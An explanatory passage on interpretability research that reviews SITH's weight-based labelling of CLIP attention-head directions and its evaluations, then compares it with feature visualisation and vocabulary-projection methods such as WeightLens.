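For the red apple, NNOMP first picks "apple" with a coefficient of 0.96, which leaves a residual of (0.224, −0.168, 0). The residual's dot product is 0.224 with "red" and 0 with "fruit", because "apple" already accounts for everything "fruit" could, so NNOMP picks "red" next. It then recalculates both coefficients, lowering "apple" to 0.75 and giving "red" 0.35, and together they reproduce the direction exactly. Without the recalculation, "apple" would have kept its coefficient of 0.96, which is too large once "red" is included.

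#### Adding a reward for coherence

NNOMP chooses whatever reduces the error most, even if the resulting list makes little sense to a reader. Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP), which Gentile and colleagues developed for SITH, changes only the first step. It scores each candidate by

score(*γ̂*) = *r* · *γ̂* + λ × (average similarity of *γ̂* to the concepts already chosen)

where *r* is the residual and λ sets the weight of the second term. With λ = 0, COMP is the same as NNOMP.

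Suppose COMP has chosen one concept and is comparing two candidates with λ = 0.3, the value Gentile and colleagues use for most of their examples. Candidate A has a residual match of 0.40 and a similarity of 0.1 to the chosen concept. Candidate B has a residual match of 0.35 and a similarity of 0.6.

| Candidate | NNOMP score | COMP score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.43 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 |

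NNOMP selects A and COMP selects B. COMP would select B with any weight above 0.1, because A's residual match is only slightly better.

A better match can outweigh the reward. In the red apple case, "red" scores 0.224 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.404 in the second round and "fruit" scores 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so COMP still selects "red". It would switch to "fruit" only if λ were above about 0.75.

COMP tends to list closely related phrases. For the strongest writing direction of a colour head in the last layer, its list is "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". TextSpan, by contrast, keeps synonyms off its lists. Synonyms make the theme of a list easier to see, but they leave less room for other parts of the direction's meaning.

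Sometimes a direction's theme is clear only from its phrases taken together. The phrases for the strongest writing direction of layer 20, head 4 are "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". They have little in common except the number two, so any one of them alone would be a misleading label.

#### The printed formula and the pseudocode

At least one text version of the main paper shows a different formula, which also divides the residual match by the number of concepts already chosen. This may be a conversion error, since the pseudocode in the supplement by Gentile and colleagues doesn't divide the residual match, and the main paper describes that term as the standard NNOMP criterion, which has no division.

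The difference would matter for long lists. The version with the extra division would in effect add up a candidate's similarities instead of averaging them, because dividing both terms by the same number doesn't change the order of the candidates. Coherence would therefore count for more with every concept chosen. Suppose four concepts are already on the list, and one candidate has a residual match of 0.20 and an average similarity of 0.1, while another has 0.10 and 0.3. The pseudocode scores them 0.23 and 0.19, so it chooses the first. With the extra division, the scores would be 0.08 and 0.115, and the second would be chosen. The two versions agree when choosing the second concept, because only one is already on the list and dividing by 1 changes nothing.

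The version with the extra division would divide by zero when choosing the first concept, so the pseudocode sets every coherence score to zero while the chosen set is empty. COMP then picks the first concept only by its match with the direction. Because all the vectors have length 1, this is the concept with the highest cosine similarity. The nearest-concepts method, NNOMP and COMP all begin with the same phrase, but in COMP that phrase also influences every later choice, so an odd first match can lead it to add related phrases.

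COMP stops after a fixed number of concepts, five in the published examples. The lists are ordered by coefficient, which may differ from the order in which COMP chose the phrases. A few lists have only four entries, probably because the last recalculation set one coefficient to zero.

### Locations in layer 22, head 2

Gentile and colleagues describe head 2 of layer 22 as a head for locations. Layers are numbered from 0, so this is the second-to-last layer. One sentence in the supplement gives layer 23, but the supplement's table and their project page both give layer 22. The table below shows the five pairs with the largest singular values. The themes come from the supplement, and the phrases are selected from COMP's lists.

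| Pair | Reading direction | Writing direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | House rooms: "cleaning living room", "hotel suite" | Outdoor locations: "outdoor concert", "park near mall entrance" |
| 2 | Street: "roadside trees", "street price" | Event rooms: "conference center", "wedding hall" |
| 3 | Backyard: "lawn parties", "relaxing on porch" | Shops: "optical store", "in bookstore" |
| 4 | Home areas: "play in back yard", "home office" | Road, automobile: "travel on roads", "nuptial procession" |
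| 5 | Celebration events: "wedding food", "birthday banquet" | Traveling areas: "metro stations", "boarding bridge" |

Gentile and colleagues report that SITH and TextSpan agree on the role of many heads, but they don't print TextSpan's list for this head next to their own. TextSpan's location list consists of named places, such as Arizona and Seoul, while the directions in the table concern kinds of place, such as shops and streets. Both would fit the label "location", although recognising Seoul and recognising a shop are different tasks. SITH also finds directions for particular places. For example, the fourth writing direction of layer 21, head 11 has the phrases "ocean beach", "surf culture", "sandiego", "catalina island" and "southern california".

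Labelling each direction separately gives a much more specific description of layer 22, head 2 than a single label for the whole head. An analyst can tell which direction corresponds to shops and which to roads, and can change the gain of one without changing the other.

But some phrases in the lists fit their themes poorly. The list for outdoor locations includes "outside budget" with a coefficient of 0.189, almost as high as the 0.194 for "outdoor concert". A budget is unrelated to the outdoors, so the phrase is probably there because the text encoder places phrases containing "outside" close together. "Street price" may be on the list for streets for the same reason. In the list for roads and automobiles, "nuptial procession" (0.178) and "escort bride" (0.174) come right after "travel on roads" (0.186). The direction may combine roads with weddings, or it may respond to something they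 share, such as a procession of cars. Alternatively, COMP may have selected one wedding phrase and then favoured the other because it was similar.

The pairing of reading and writing directions is harder to explain. Taken literally, the first pair means that the more the head's input resembles a room in a house, the more the head adds the direction labelled "outdoor locations" to the class token. Other heads similarly pair "women" with "men" and "yellow" with "blue". Gentile and colleagues take the pairs as evidence that reading and writing directions are aligned in meaning, since both usually belong to the same theme, but they don't explain why a head would read one concept and write a contrasting one.

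The reading label may be less accurate because it relies on a projection that the model learned for the end of the network. The labels also cover only one side of each direction. If the input points away from "house rooms", *x* · *u* is negative and the head writes the opposite of the "outdoor locations" direction. The published table gives no phrases for that opposite. Finding out which side real images usually fall on would require running them through the model.

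## How well the weight-based labels hold up

COMP returns a list of phrases for any direction, even a meaningless one, so the list alone is not evidence that the label is right. Gentile and colleagues therefore checked SITH's labels in several ways, then used the labels to edit CLIP. The labels come from the weights, but the checks rely on a language model's judgement, images, or both.

### Fidelity and coherence

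Fidelity measures how closely the phrases add up to the direction they describe. The direction is in the residual stream, but the phrases are in the shared space, so Gentile and colleagues first map the sum of the phrases back to the residual stream. They add the average image vector, undo CLIP's final projection with a pseudo-inverse (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square), and rescale the result to length 1. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between this result and the original direction.

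GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, rated the coherence of each list from 1 to 5. Its instructions gave cat whiskers, feline fur and a purring sound as an example of a 5, and quantum tunneling, a vintage toaster, municipal zoning and a hiking trail as an example of a 1.

They compared the three ways of naming a direction, using lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 phrases. The nearest phrases formed coherent lists but reconstructed the direction poorly. Longer lists hardly helped, because another synonym for "red" adds little to those already listed. NNOMP reconstructed the directions well, but its lists were less coherent even with five phrases. COMP's lists were more coherent than NNOMP's and reconstructed the directions much better than the nearest phrases did. The pattern was the same in all four layers and for the reading directions in the last layer.

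The scores appear only in plots, and for the three earlier layers the fidelity scale ends at 0.7. A fidelity of 0.7 means the phrases account for about half of a direction's squared length. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge no method reconstructs every direction perfectly, even with 50 phrases. They suspect some directions also carry noise that no human concept describes.

The printed coefficients allow a rough check on single labels, because the cosine similarity between the phrases' weighted sum and the direction can't exceed the coefficients' total. This limit holds because each phrase's vector has length 1 and, once COMP has recalculated the coefficients, the length of the sum equals its cosine similarity to the direction in the shared space. For the strongest writing direction of the colour head in the last layer, the coefficients of "pink red" and the other four phrases add up to 0.91.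 For the strongest writing direction of a letter head in the same layer, the coefficients of "mcos", "msfc", "mvcs", "mcls" and "µcs" add up to only 0.38. "The letter M" is a clear label for this direction, but the phrases behind it account for at most 15% of the direction's squared length.

Fidelity also depends on the size of the concept pool. Gentile and colleagues tried four pools: TextSpan's 3,498 sentences, 15,000 common words and word pairs from image captions, the 153,000 entries of the dictionary WordNet, and the 1.35 million entries of ConceptNet, a multilingual database of concepts. ConceptNet gave the highest fidelity with every naming method and list length, and they used it for their main results.

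A larger pool of phrases contains a closer match for almost any vector, including a meaningless one. If ConceptNet's vectors were spread evenly over the 768 dimensions of the shared space, the best match for a random direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.18, and five phrases would reconstruct the direction with a fidelity of nearly 0.4. Real phrases cluster together, so the true figures are probably different. Gentile and colleagues don't report fidelity or coherence for random directions. Those results would show how much of each score comes from the pool and the algorithm.

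COMP selects phrases partly for their similarity to each other, so one would expect it to get a better coherence rating than NNOMP. The rating also doesn't test whether the label is true. Five phrases about dogs would get a 5 even if the direction had nothing to do with dogs.

### Accuracy with reconstructed directions

If the phrases capture what matters about a direction, CLIP should work almost as well with the sum of the phrases in place of the direction. Gentile and colleagues replaced the writing directions in the last layer with these reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy on four benchmarks, including ImageNet and collections of flowers and pets. For comparison, they also set the output of every head in that layer to zero. They describe the loss of accuracy from the reconstructions as negligible and conclude that leaving out the rest of each direction doesn't harm performance.

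The zero-shot classification test is stronger evidence than the coherence ratings because it doesn't depend on a judge, but it compares images only with text. The reconstructions are built mainly from text vectors, so they are likely to keep the parts of a direction that correspond to text. They could lose other parts that matter for another task, such as finding visually similar images. The test also covered only one layer at a time, and the heads kept their original reading directions and singular values.

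### Agreement with images

The next test checked the labels against images. For every image in CC12M, Gentile and colleagues compared the class token's state at a given layer with each direction from that layer. They then showed the judge each direction's phrases and a collage of its four best-matching images. The judge gave 2 points for an identifiable relation between the phrases and the images, 1 for a weak one and 0 for none. Two images showing the same listed theme were enough for 2 points, and they told the judge to "be imaginative" and consider symbolic connections.

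SITH's average scores were high in all four layers and highest in the last. TextSpan scored lower, both with its own sentences and with ConceptNet. Gentile and colleagues attribute this to its coarser explanations. However, the two tasks differ in difficulty, because TextSpan's list has to describe a whole head, while SITH's has to describe only one of the head's 64 directions.

Images can explain phrases that look like noise. The letter head's phrases include "msfc", for example, and the matching pictures have watermarks containing those letters. CLIP apparently recognizes text in images, and this head passes on some of that information.

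The test is stronger evidence linking the phrases to the direction than to the head. The class token's state is the sum of everything that earlier layers and other heads have added, so an image can match a direction even if the head contributed nothing. A random direction also has best-matching images, and they may well resemble each other, as the top sentences for random directions in BERT did. A comparison with random directions would therefore be as useful here as for fidelity.

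Gentile and colleagues also labelled heads in two other sizes of OpenCLIP and in MobileCLIP, which has a different design. They found heads for colours in both OpenCLIP models, for locations in the larger OpenCLIP model and in MobileCLIP, and for numbers in MobileCLIP. They think this supports the hypothesis that different networks develop similar parts. The published tables cover only one to four heads per model, which is enough to show that such heads recur but not how many of a model's heads have a clear theme.

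### Single directions with several meanings

Splitting a head into directions gives smaller pieces, but some are still mixed. Gentile and colleagues describe layer 22, head 3 as a head for objects and body parts. The phrases for its second writing direction are "shirt arm" (0.304), "nest table" (0.187), "tablebases", "tabletopped" and "table", and they name the theme "shirt, table". The head's fifth writing direction combines jackets, mugs and wristwatches, and they call it "miscellaneous objects". In the materials head of the last layer, one direction has the theme "steel + drink".

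TextSpan gave nearly the same mixture for layer 22, head 3. The first five descriptions Gandelsman and colleagues list for this head are legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table. Dividing the head into 64 directions did not separate tables from clothes.

SVD can produce such mixtures even when a head handles two concepts separately. Suppose a head reads shirts and tables from input directions at right angles, and writes (1, 0) for a shirt and (0.6, 0.8) for a table. The two outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but SVD always returns writing directions at right angles. The stronger one is (0.89, 0.45), halfway between shirt and table. The weaker one is (−0.45, 0.89), the difference between them. COMP can't express a difference, so it would label this direction "table", or "shirt" if the signs were reversed.

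The example shows that a direction can be mixed even when neither the label nor the head is faulty, although it doesn't prove that the mixture in layer 22 arose this way. The mixture matters for editing because reducing the real head's second singular value to suppress shirts would probably suppress tables too. On their project page, Gentile and colleagues call SITH's explanations monosemantic, meaning that each refers to a single concept, but their own tables contain these exceptions.

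### Waterbirds

The most direct comparison between editing whole heads and editing single directions uses the Waterbirds benchmark. It places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on pictures of water or land, and the model has to name the type of bird. Classifiers tend to rely on the background, so they misclassify landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. If the groups were equally large, a model that used only the background would have an overall accuracy of 50% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

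Gandelsman and colleagues read TextSpan's descriptions and marked by hand the heads for geographical locations and for locations in the image. They replaced the direct effects of these heads with averages. (They describe mean-ablation in the main text but mention zeroing in one appendix table caption.) The table shows the Large model's accuracy, in percent, before and after the change.

| | Water background | Land background |
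|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 |
| Landbirds | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |

The two groups with misleading backgrounds improved greatly, while the other two barely changed. Results were weaker in other sizes of the model. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 57.5% in the smaller ViT-B/16 and from 37.2% to 43.3% in the larger ViT-H/14. In ViT-H/14, accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%, so some of the removed information had been helping.

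SITH's 4,096 directions in the Large model are too many to read by hand, so Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each direction's list of phrases from 1 to 5 for how strongly it referred to an outdoor scene or location. They then set the singular value of every direction rated 3 or higher to zero. The next table shows their results alongside the originally published results for TextSpan.

| Experiment | Change to the Large model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
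|---|---|---|---|
| SITH | None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| SITH | Random directions removed, average of five runs | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| SITH | TextSpan's heads set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| SITH | SITH's directions removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |
| TextSpan | None | 73.1 | 47.7 |
| TextSpan | Ten random heads removed, best of five trials | not given | 57.7 |
| TextSpan | TextSpan's heads replaced with averages | 84.2 | 72.9 |

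In the SITH experiment, SITH's worst-group accuracy falls between those of two versions of TextSpan, which differ by 4.9 points. It is 2.6 points higher than that of a version that sets the heads to zero, and 2.3 points lower than that of the published version, which replaces them with averages and reached 72.9%. On the project page, Gentile and colleagues conclude that finer editing can be more effective than removing whole heads, but the comparison that favors SITH uses the version that sets heads to zero.

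Unlike mean-ablation, zeroing also removes what a head adds to every picture. If a location head slightly favoured "landbird" whatever the background, zeroing it would shift every prediction towards "waterbird". Mean-ablation needs images, so Gentile and colleagues had a good reason to compare the methods without it. Their result shows an advantage for SITH when neither edit may use data, but it doesn't show that SITH beats TextSpan as published. SITH might also do better with mean-ablation, but they report no test of this.

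Even without data, the 2.6 points may not come from the finer edit alone. SITH also uses a different concept pool, and a language model instead of a person selects what to remove. One could isolate the effect of editing directions by having the same judge select both heads and directions using the same concept pool. The interventions also differ, because Gandelsman and colleagues changed only direct effects, while SITH sets singular values to zero, which changes the weights and therefore what later layers receive.

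The random baselines are even less comparable. Gandelsman and colleagues compared TextSpan with the best of five random trials, which is a demanding standard, while Gentile and colleagues compared SITH with an average. If removing random heads gave 40%, 45%, 48%, 50% and 57.7% in five trials, the best would be 57.7% but the average only about 48%, almost the same as for the intact model. SITH's advantage of 25.5 points over its baseline, against 15.2 for TextSpan, is therefore not evidence that SITH chooses better. Within each paper, however, the parts chosen by label clearly do better than random ones, so both sets of labels contain information about backgrounds.

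Other ways of splitting up CLIP's representations produce similar gains. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao et al., 2026) reports a 22.6% increase in worst-group accuracy after removing background concepts on a popular dataset of this kind, compared with SITH's gain of 22.7 points. The two figures may be for different models or measures, but they suggest that CLIP's information about image backgrounds is fairly easy to find, with or without reading the weights.

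### Suppressing unsafe content

The same procedure had a much smaller effect when it was used to make retrieval safer. The ViSU dataset pairs safe and unsafe versions of images and captions. A query can be a text or an image, and the model should return the matching safe item even if the query is unsafe. The score is the percentage of queries for which the right item is among the first ten results.

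Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each direction's phrases against seven categories of unsafe content, such as violence and sexual content. TextSpan's own sentences would not have worked for this because they exclude unsafe concepts, which ConceptNet includes. The table compares the edited model with the original and with Safe-CLIP, which was trained specifically for safety.

| Model | Safe text query | Safe image query | Unsafe text query | Unsafe image query |
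|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 75.1 | 77.0 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| OpenCLIP edited with SITH | 74.5 | 77.3 | 29.5 | 40.4 |
| Safe-CLIP | 69.2 | 73.9 | 46.3 | 62.3 |

The edit raised the score by only 0.2 points with unsafe text queries and 1.5 points with unsafe images. Safe-CLIP scored 46.3 and 62.3, which is 17 to 22 points above the edited model. It started from OpenAI's CLIP rather than OpenCLIP, so the difference can't be due to the safety method alone, but a gap this large leaves little doubt that SITH's edit is far from a replacement for safety training. Gentile and colleagues emphasise that their model outperforms Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but so does the unedited OpenCLIP, and the edit made results for safe text queries slightly worse.

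The rule for changing the directions may be part of the problem. Gentile and colleagues set the singular value to 0 for directions rated 4 or 5, and to −1 for those rated 3. Setting it to −1 reverses what the head writes along that direction, and if the original value was 0.5, it also doubles the strength. Directions moderately related to unsafe content can therefore change more than strongly related ones. One of the judge's examples of a 3 is a list of blood, a hospital, a doctor and surgery, so the edit could reverse a direction for ordinary medical scenes.

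Unsafe content may also be harder to remove than backgrounds because CLIP represents it in more places, including feed-forward blocks and earlier layers that SITH didn't edit. The published results include no random baseline for retrieval, so they can't distinguish this explanation from a poor choice of directions.

### Adjusting singular values for a task

Gentile and colleagues also used the labels to strengthen useful directions. First, they applied COMP to the names of a task's classes, after removing those names from the pool, which gave them a list of properties relevant to the task. They then scored each writing direction *v* by

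*R*(*v*) = Σ *w*ₖ × (highest similarity of phrase *k* to any phrase on the task's list)

where *w*ₖ is the phrase's coefficient. They multiplied the direction's singular value by

α = max(0.8, *R*(*v*) + τ)

with the threshold τ setting how relevant a direction must be to be strengthened.

Suppose τ is 0.6 and a direction has three phrases with coefficients of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If their highest similarities to the task's list are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, *R* is 0.48 and the singular value grows by 8%. If all three similarities are 0.2, *R* is 0.12, and the lower limit reduces the singular value by 20%.

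| Zero-shot accuracy | Flowers 102 | FGVC-Aircraft | DTD (textures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 76.5 | 36.6 | 50.1 |
| Random scaling | 76.4 | 36.3 | 49.9 |
| Scaling based on SITH's labels | 77.5 | 36.9 | 50.9 |

The gains are small, at 1.0, 0.3 and 0.8 points, but random scaling slightly lowered accuracy on all three datasets. Gentile and colleagues don't report how much the random results varied, so it is hard to tell whether the 0.3-point gain on aircraft is due to chance.

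The formula also penalises directions that COMP describes incompletely. No similarity exceeds 1, so *R* can't exceed the sum of the coefficients. For the letter M direction, that limit is 0.38, even for a task that only involved recognising that letter. With τ at 0.6, the direction's factor would stay below 1.

Singular values can also be learned from labelled examples. *CLIP-SVD* (Koleilat et al., 2026) adapts CLIP this way, changing 0.04% of the model's parameters, and reports state-of-the-art accuracy on 11 natural and 10 biomedical datasets when only a few examples are available. Adjusting singular values is therefore a useful way to adapt CLIP. SITH's smaller gains come from its weight-based labels alone, without any examples.

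### What changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower task. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the Large model separately on flowers, pets and birds, for ten rounds each, changing only the value and output weights of the last four layers. They repeated the experiment with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions.

To compare each head before and after, they adapted the score that Basile and colleagues had used to compare heads across image collections:

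similarity = √(Σ (|cosₙ| σₙ σ′ₙ)² / Σ (σₙ σ′ₙ)²)

where cosₙ is the cosine similarity of the *n*th pair of old and new writing directions, and σₙ and σ′ₙ are the singular values before and after fine-tuning. A score of 1 means that all the directions stayed the same. The scores were high for all three datasets and both ways of training, so the directions barely moved. However, directions with small singular values count for little in the score, so they could change a great deal without lowering it much.

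They then applied SVD to the difference between the new and old W_VO and had COMP label the resulting directions. After training on flowers, the labels included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower"; after pets, "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau"; and after birds, "black catbird" and "chiffchaff". For all three tasks, GPT-5-mini judged most of the directions relevant to the task.

The specific examples are more persuasive than the judge's count, because the instructions made a positive answer easy. Only one of the five phrases had to be related, and anything related to nature counted for flowers, as did anything related to animals for pets and birds. If each unrelated phrase had a 20% chance of qualifying by accident, 67% of lists of five unrelated phrases would pass. Asking the judge the flower question about the model trained on pets, or about the original directions, would have shown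 how often this happens.

Gentile and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reweights existing directions and doesn't learn entirely new features. The results fit this conclusion but don't establish it. Suppose a head passes on redness with a gain of 3 and roundness with a gain of 1, and fine-tuning makes it also write 0.1 of roundness for each unit of redness it reads. The writing directions turn by only about 2 degrees, so the similarity score stays close to 1. Yet the head has gained a link from redness to roundness that changing the two original gains could not produce.

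If fine-tuning only reweighted the original directions, every direction of the weight change would be one of the original directions. Gentile and colleagues could test this by comparing the two sets. They could also keep the original directions, copy only the new gains along them into the model, and measure how much of the improvement on flowers, pets or birds remained.

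## Other data-free routes: synthesised inputs and language-model weights

Researchers explained networks without a probe dataset long before SITH. Feature visualisation starts with random noise and changes the pixels until a chosen unit responds strongly. The resulting image is meant to show what the unit detects. Language models allow a more direct method, because an analyst can compare a model's weights with the vectors of the words in its vocabulary.

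### Building an image from noise

Training adjusts a network's weights while the images stay the same. Feature visualisation freezes the weights and adjusts the image. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the rule for one step as

*x* ← *x* + η ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*

where *x* is the image, *f*(*x*) is the unit's activation and η is the step size. The derivative gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the activation, and the step is repeated many times.

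*Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that synthesising an image should separate what causes an activation from what merely coincides with it. Even if every dog in a probe dataset is standing on grass, an image built from noise should contain grass only if grass raises the activation.

In practice, the rule alone produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit responds strongly. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. To get a recognisable picture, researchers subtract a penalty *r*(*x*), called a regulariser:

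*x*\* = argmax (*f*(*x*) − *r*(*x*))

A common penalty is total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains that this penalty is used because photographs are typically smooth.

Suppose an image has three pixels with values between 0 and 1, and a unit weights them by 1, −0.2 and 1. Without a penalty, the best image is (1, 0, 1), with an activation of 2. Its total variation is also 2, so a penalty of 0.3 times the total variation lowers its score to 1.4. The plain white image (1, 1, 1) has an activation of only 1.8 but no penalty, so it now scores higher. The penalty, which comes from an assumption about photographs rather than from the network, has hidden the fact that a dark middle pixel increases the unit's activation.

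*Feature Visualization* places regularisers on a spectrum. Without any, the result is an adversarial example. At the other end, the analyst allows only real images from a dataset, and the misleading coincidences return. Two kinds of regulariser fall in between. Penalties on fine detail also suppress real edges, and random shifts and rotations during the optimisation remove patterns that work only in one exact position. A generative model trained on real images is a stronger regulariser and gives the most realistic pictures, but it's unclear which parts come from the network and which from the generative model. Even the article's own technique for handling colour uses correlations between colours measured on the training set.

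Newer methods still face this trade-off. *SALVE* (2025) applies feature visualisation to the features of a sparse autoencoder, still with smoothness penalties and random transformations. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until the activations it produces in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For a unit inside the network, the references are the patches of training images that activate it most. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer report that people find the results easier to understand than older visualisations. But the results depend on the choice of reference images, so this form of feature visualisation needs a probe dataset, which the method was originally meant to avoid.

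### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether synthetic images help people predict what a unit will do. They used Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and the visualisation method from the 2017 article. In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a feature map (a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions) and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either synthetic or photographs from ImageNet.

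| Reference images | First experiment (10 people) | Second experiment (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% correct | 72% correct |
| Photographs | 92% correct | 91% correct |

Guessing would give 50%, so the synthetic images did help. But the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a simple baseline, worked better. In the first experiment, people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and feature maps hand-picked for clear visualisations did not give significantly better results than randomly chosen ones.

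The task was easy by design: the two photographs came from opposite ends of the feature map's range, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a typical case. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also criticises a later test of this type because participants can succeed by grouping similar pictures. If the least activating images show corn, participants can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues also showed the least activating images, and three participants said they relied on them. However, photographs still beat synthetic images when participants saw only strongly activating images.

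The more important limitation for dataset dependence is that the reference and test photographs both came from ImageNet's validation set. A pattern that holds only in ImageNet would have helped participants as much as one that holds everywhere. The experiment therefore shows that photographs are better than synthetic images for predicting behaviour on photographs of the same kind. Testing whether synthetic images have an advantage elsewhere would require showing people references from ImageNet and then testing them on sketches or satellite images.

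### Why a strong response can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a network's visualisations can be changed almost at will. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that distinguishes photographs from visualisations in progress. It passes on the original unit's response to photographs, but substitutes a different unit's response during visualisation, so that visualising a feather unit, for example, produces images of donuts. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

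A company could use such a circuit to deceive an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues focused more on whether ordinary networks also treat visualisations and photographs differently. In each layer of an unmodified Inception V1, they compared the activations produced by a visualisation of a class with those produced by photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for a picture made for the "cat" unit were about as different from those for a photograph of a cat as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

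They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The experiment covers one network and one visualisation method, but they also prove more generally that knowing exactly which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest activations is usually not enough to predict its activation on other inputs.

Two units can have identical visualisations but respond differently to the same input. Suppose one unit computes 0.9 × redness + 0.1 × roundness and another computes 0.1 × redness + 0.9 × roundness, with both properties between 0 and 1. Both units respond most to something fully red and fully round, and least to something neither red nor round, so their visualisations would be identical. Yet for a fully red square with a roundness of 0, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1, a difference we could see by looking at the weights.

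The input that produces the strongest response may also lie far outside the range of natural inputs. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), an optimised image activated the face area in a model of brain responses about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. The gap is larger in BERT. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) optimised an input vector for each of 924 neurons, without a regulariser. These vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the real word that activated each neuron most.

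The optimised vectors didn't resemble words either. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.124, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Baeumel and colleagues infer that a single word can't capture what a neuron encodes, because a single word reaches only 3% of the neuron's potential activation. But the optimised vectors and the vocabulary lie in separate parts of the space, so the remaining 97% may have little to do with how the neuron responds to text.

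Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, including real examples.

### Reading weights through the vocabulary

A language model already contains two tables that connect its internal vectors to tokens. The embedding table *E* gives each token the vector that enters the residual stream, and the unembedding table W_U turns the final vector into a score for every next token. Every block reads from and writes to this same stream, so an analyst can multiply a block's weight vectors by either table. Multiplying by *E* shows which tokens a reading direction matches, and multiplying by W_U shows which tokens a writing direction promotes. Geva and others (2021) and Dar and others (2023) developed this approach, and Millidge and Black (2022) applied it to the singular vectors of weight matrices.

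Elhelo and Geva extend the idea to the function of a whole attention head. They multiply the head's value-output matrix by both tables:

*M* = *E* W_VO W_U

Each entry of *M* shows how strongly the head promotes one token when it attends to another. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, "France" has the embedding (1, 0.1) and "Japan" has (0.1, 1). W_VO has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0). The head then writes (0.2, 2) for "France" and (2, 0.2) for "Japan". If "Paris" reads only the second entry and "Tokyo" only the first, the scores are:

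| Token the head attends to | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | 0.2 |
| Japan | 0.2 | 2 |

If the same pattern held for many countries, the head could be labelled "country to capital". Checking this requires a list of countries and capitals, but not running any text through the model.

The table doesn't show whether the head ever attends to a country's name. It also uses the original embeddings as the head's input, although a head in a later layer receives vectors that many earlier blocks have changed. SITH makes a similar approximation for directions from earlier layers. Language models have the advantage of a built-in vocabulary, whereas SITH needs a separate text encoder and concept pool.

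### WeightLens

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, developed WeightLens to deal with some of these problems. It describes the features of a transcoder, a small network that imitates a feed-forward block while keeping only a few features active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is

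activation of the earlier feature × (*d* · *e*)

where *d* is the earlier feature's decoder vector and *e* is the later feature's encoder vector. The first factor depends on the text, but the second depends only on the weights. (The full calculation also adjusts for the layers in between.)

WeightLens describes a feature in three steps:

1. It projects the encoder vector onto the embedding table and keeps tokens with unusually high scores. The decoder vector and the unembedding table give a list of promoted tokens in the same way.
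2. It finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds their tokens to the candidates.
3. It runs each candidate token through the model on its own and keeps only those that activate the feature.

For GPT-2, "unusually high" in the first step means at least four standard deviations above the average. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so if the scores followed a normal distribution, one or two tokens would pass by chance for each feature, which is enough to make some kind of check necessary.

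The second step can correctly label a feature that a simple projection would mislabel. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B responds to forms of the word "all", but its strongest tokens in the embedding table are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But it has a very strong connection to a feature in layer 18 whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL".

The third step removes false labels but can also remove true ones. For example, a feature in layer 3 is active on code that draws plots and is strongly connected to an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". Neither word activates the layer 3 feature without context, so the description omits plotting. It keeps "receptor" because that token does activate the feature without context and often appears in texts that activate it strongly.

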